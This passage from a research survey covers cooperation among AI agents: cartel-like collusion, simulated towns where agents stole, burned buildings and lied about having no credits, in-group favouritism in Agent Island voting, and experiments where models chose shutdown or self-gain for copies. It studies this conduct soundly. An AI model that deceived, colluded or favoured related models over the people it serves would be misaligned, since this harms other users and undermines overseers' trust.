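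Some agreements should not be enforceable. In the traveler's dilemma, the "cooperative" outcome is for two sellers to keep their prices high, and a contract to do this between real competitors would generally be illegal price-fixing. The researchers warn that cooperation among agents can be collusion against everyone else. Their measure of success counts only the players' earnings, so a cartel can score as well as a useful contract.

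Even an enforceable and legitimate contract can't cover everything. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that if contracts can't distinguish all the relevant future situations, some welfare loss remains that no common mechanism can remove. Suppose an agent gains 3 points a day by running a large job on a shared server. The job takes 1 point from the other users on quiet days and 5 on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The agent can tell which kind of day it is, but the contract's terms can't depend on that.

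A selfish agent runs a job every day if the contract charges less than 3 points for it, and never runs one if the contract charges more. The total gain averages zero either way. An agent that counts the other users' losses as its own would run jobs only on quiet days, for an average gain of 1 point a day. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* therefore argues for writing good rules and also building prosocial agents, which give weight to others' welfare.

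But a prosocial agent may not survive if users choose agents by earnings. Without a charge, the considerate agent in this example earns its user 1.5 points a day, and the selfish one earns 3. A charge narrows the gap, but the selfish agent still earns more as long as running a job is profitable. Users would switch to it unless they also cared about the other users, or those users could respond to what the agent did.

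Agents that interact repeatedly can respond to their partners' past behaviour without a mediator or an enforceable contract, but they still have to recognise those partners. If a user replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the same account, the other agents will still see the old model's record. They may therefore keep cooperating for a while even if the new model does not.

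## Open-ended simulations with agents from several developers

In most of the experiments so far, agents chose between a few moves with known payoffs. Deployed agents usually have more freedom and may not know which models they are dealing with. Two projects from 2026 come closer to these conditions. One kept agents in simulated towns for two weeks, and the other had them form alliances and vote each other out of a game. Both raise the question of whether agents behave differently towards their own kind.

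### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. Each town had ten agents with the same ten roles, such as risk researcher and conflict mediator. In four towns, one model ran all the agents. In the fifth, Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two agents each, and Grok and Gemini ran three each. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them talk, write and vote on laws, but also punch, steal and burn buildings.

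Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Every few days, the agents voted on whose achievements deserved more credits. They could also give credits to each other.

| Town | Alive at the end (of 10) | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
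| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI's web report, *Emergence World*, and cover punches, thefts and arson. The last column counts false claims that Akkil and colleagues could check against the town's records.

Less crime did not mean that more agents survived. All ten Gemini agents survived despite 683 crimes in their town, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes and died out because they did too little to get energy. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none left and would shut down without their help. This is closer to free-riding than arson is, because the agent lives off the others' generosity while keeping its own credits. But the count exaggerates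 how often agents lied, since telling five others the same lie added five to the total.

Only three agents in the mixed town survived. If every agent had fared as its model did elsewhere, five would have survived, two Claude and three Gemini. Agents could run out of energy, but they could also vote to delete someone, and a Gemini agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

#### The Claude agents in the mixed town

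According to Emergence AI, Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town, which suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The press repeated the claim. Donmez (2026) reported "theft, coercion, and other misconduct" by Claude agents, and SAN, a news site, wrote that Claude had stolen energy to survive.

The log excerpts in Akkil and colleagues' paper show much less. One of the two Claude agents, the risk researcher Kade, made one threat and committed two thefts in 4,122 actions. The other committed no violations. All three of Kade's acts targeted Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice, and Akkil and colleagues call them retaliatory.

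Retaliation is different from learning to steal. Kade harmed only the agent that had harmed it, as a conditional cooperator might, whereas an agent that had adopted theft as a norm would probably have stolen from others too. Nobody in the Claude town burned anyone's home, so the comparison can't show whether Claude agents would have retaliated there too.

The mixed town changed Grok's behaviour far more. Violations fell from 4.6% of actions in the Grok town to 0.4% among the three Grok agents in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. The roles could also explain the difference, because the Grok town's figure covers all ten roles and the mixed town's covers only three. Violation rates varied widely even among agents running on the same model. The rates for the three Gemini agents in the mixed town ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, and two of them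 committed 91% of the violations in the paper's count.

#### What one reported run can support

Emergence AI ran each town several times and published figures from one "representative" run. Akkil and colleagues write that the numbers varied between runs but the overall pattern of each town did not. If so, we can be fairly confident that, with these prompts, towns of Grok agents tend to collapse and towns of Claude agents don't. We can't be as confident about Kade's three acts, because they come from a single run. Both the company and the paper say they are not making causal claims about the models.

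Emergence AI designed the town, defined the crimes and chose which run to report, so independent checks would be useful. Some of its figures are inconsistent. The web report gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also gives Flora 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another. The researchers were more careful about deception. A language model flagged 28 cases in the mixed town, and they confirmed only 12. The company has released its prompts and logs, so others can recount.

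The prompt may also have encouraged some of the crime. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching as one way to raise it, but then labeled physical violence as criminal. A high crime count could therefore partly reflect how a model handles conflicting guidance.

The four models used in the towns also differed in size. Affonso counted Claude Sonnet 4.6 among his frontier models, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini among the smaller ones. It is therefore unclear from the towns how much of the contrast comes from the developer. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models because the simulation needed so many actions, and they warn that each developer's best model might behave differently.

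A fairer test of whether agents pick up bad behaviour from others would repeat the mixed town many times and rotate the models through the roles. It would also add a scripted arsonist to the Claude town to see whether Claude agents retaliate when no other models are present.

### Voting for a relative in Agent Island

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran far more games, each of them shorter. Each of the 999 games had seven players, drawn from 49 models and given anonymous names. In each of five rounds, players talked privately in pairs, made a public pitch and voted one player out. The five eliminated players then chose the winner from the two who remained. No model played against a copy of itself, but several models from the same developer could be in one game.

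In games where the two finalists came from different developers, Murphy found that voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist if it came from their own developer (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). This estimate adjusts for some developers' finalists being more popular with all voters.

| Finalist's developer | Extra support from voters of the same developer (percentage points) | p-value |
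|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 | <0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | 0.178 |

Only OpenAI's figure is statistically significant by itself. Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI, but the data are too uncertain to show that Google's or xAI's models differ from Anthropic's.

A preference of this size can matter in a close vote. Suppose five voters each have a 50% chance of choosing either finalist. If one of them is 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist from its own developer, that finalist's chance of winning rises to about 53%. With three such voters, it rises to about 59%. A developer with many models in use would therefore benefit most from this favouritism. OpenAI had 11 of the 49 models in the pool, including GPT-5.5, which won 68 of its 152 games. Murphy acknowledges that the preference casts doubt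 on his ranking method, which assumes that a model's strength doesn't depend on who else is playing.

#### How voters could recognise a relative

Since the names were anonymous, voters could judge the other players only by their words and actions. In one published game, a player noticed that two others had used nearly identical phrases in their pitches and accused them of coordinating. The excerpt doesn't show which models were playing.

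*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition directly. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, built on models from up to five open-weight families, worked on a shared task such as electing a leader. When agents saw labels showing each member's family, the groups split along those lines. They split in the same way when the labels were false or were just colours, but didn't split by family when there were no labels. Labels also lowered the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%, although revealing model names had made no difference in the managed public goods game.

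This suggests that agents rarely identify models from their own family by writing alone. But the test measured whether groups split into camps, and it could easily miss an eight-point tilt in a vote. Del Giudice and colleagues also found that models gave slightly higher probability to text written by their own family, even without labels. A voter might prefer a pitch from its own family because it reads more naturally, without recognising who wrote it.

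Similarity of style doesn't explain the differences between developers very well. In Affonso's games, Anthropic's models explained their moves in similar words, while OpenAI's models resembled other developers' models more than each other. If voters preferred a familiar style, Anthropic's models should show the strongest preference for their own developer's models in Agent Island, but they show the weakest. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different models and kinds of text.

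Models from one developer may also agree on what makes a good player, and so reward the same behaviour. Or they may have become allies earlier in the game, and use the final vote to reward a particular player for that. Murphy's regression adjusts for the average popularity of each finalist's developer, but not for how strong the individual finalist was. Comparing voters within the same game would remove that problem, because they all judge the same two finalists.

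A further experiment could separate recognition from style. Researchers could have an unrelated model rewrite both final pitches in the same style, then show them to new voters who haven't played, with true, false or no developer names attached. If voters' preferences followed the names, the cause would be the developer's identity. If the preferences disappeared after rewriting, the cause would be style, and if they remained without names, it would be shared judgement.

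### Reasons for helping a similar agent

Even if agents recognise their relatives, they could have different reasons for helping them. An agent may value the other's success, expect something in return, or treat the other as itself. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that these reasons often lead to the same behaviour, so researchers need situations in which the reasons lead to different choices.

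Real cases rarely provide such situations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines, for the research organisation METR, how OpenAI agents jointly attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), METR documented agents that gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group. Perrault and Wilder point out that it is hard to tell from the public evidence whether such agents valued the others' success or had another reason.

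In Perrault and Wilder's own experiment, each model had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep and would shut down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between offers that affected both itself and another model. In the baseline version, the other model would never learn what the chooser had picked. Some offers traded credits between the two. Another shut down the chooser but gave the other model 10,000 extra credits. A third shut down the other model and gave the chooser 100 extra credits.

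Together, these offers can distinguish the three reasons. The table shows what an agent with only one of them would be expected to do.

| Reason for helping | Gives the other credits in secret | Shuts down so that the other gains | Lets the other shut down for its own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the other's success | Yes | Yes, if it values it enough | No |
| Expects a return | No | No | Yes |
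| Treats the other as itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the most informative for an agent that makes sacrifices. An agent that cares about another would not let it shut down for a small gain, but an agent that regards both as itself loses little when one stops, as long as the other continues with more credits.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fitted the last row when the prompt called the other model its "continuation". It valued the other's credits as much as its own and often accepted both kinds of shutdown. When the prompt called the other model a "fork", Sol still valued its credits equally but almost never shut down for it. Both prompts said the other model had a copy of Sol's entire context, so any practical reason to help it applied equally in both cases. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol was responding to how close the relationship sounded.

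To test whether the models were generous because they expected something in return, the researchers told them that future partners would see their choices. Sol then gave more credits to other models, which suggests that it partly wanted a good reputation. Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 reacted similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, because it was already generous to nearly everyone. It valued other models' credits as much as its own, gave up its own place for them and refused to let them shut down, which fits the first row. However, it was more willing to let a model shut down if that model had spent its spare credits on video games.

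Giving credits is ambiguous, because an agent might give them to another that will spend them on a shared goal. Preferred tasks are less useful than credits for reaching such a goal, so Perrault and Wilder also allowed models to give up tasks they preferred to let the other agent have more of its own preferred tasks. Sol did this about half the time for its continuation and less often for others. Fable nearly always did it.

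In a final version, the models were told that researchers would repeat the test many times and score them on their average credits. If copies of a model all make the same choice, each can gain by helping the others. Only Fable seemed to act on this, by favouring its copies over other models. Sol and GLM mostly kept more for themselves.

The credits were fictional, and Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can alter the models' behaviour dramatically. Asking the models for their reasons is not reliable either, because summaries of Sol's reasoning often left out the motive that its choices revealed. If the results hold in real use, a deployer could get Sol to share more by making agents' records public, but this would make little difference to Fable.

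The same distinction narrows the possible explanations for the votes in Agent Island. Votes were private and the game ended right after the vote, so a voter could not expect anything in return from the winner. The voter could still have been repaying an earlier ally, and the game does not test whether it valued a relative's success or saw the relative as itself.
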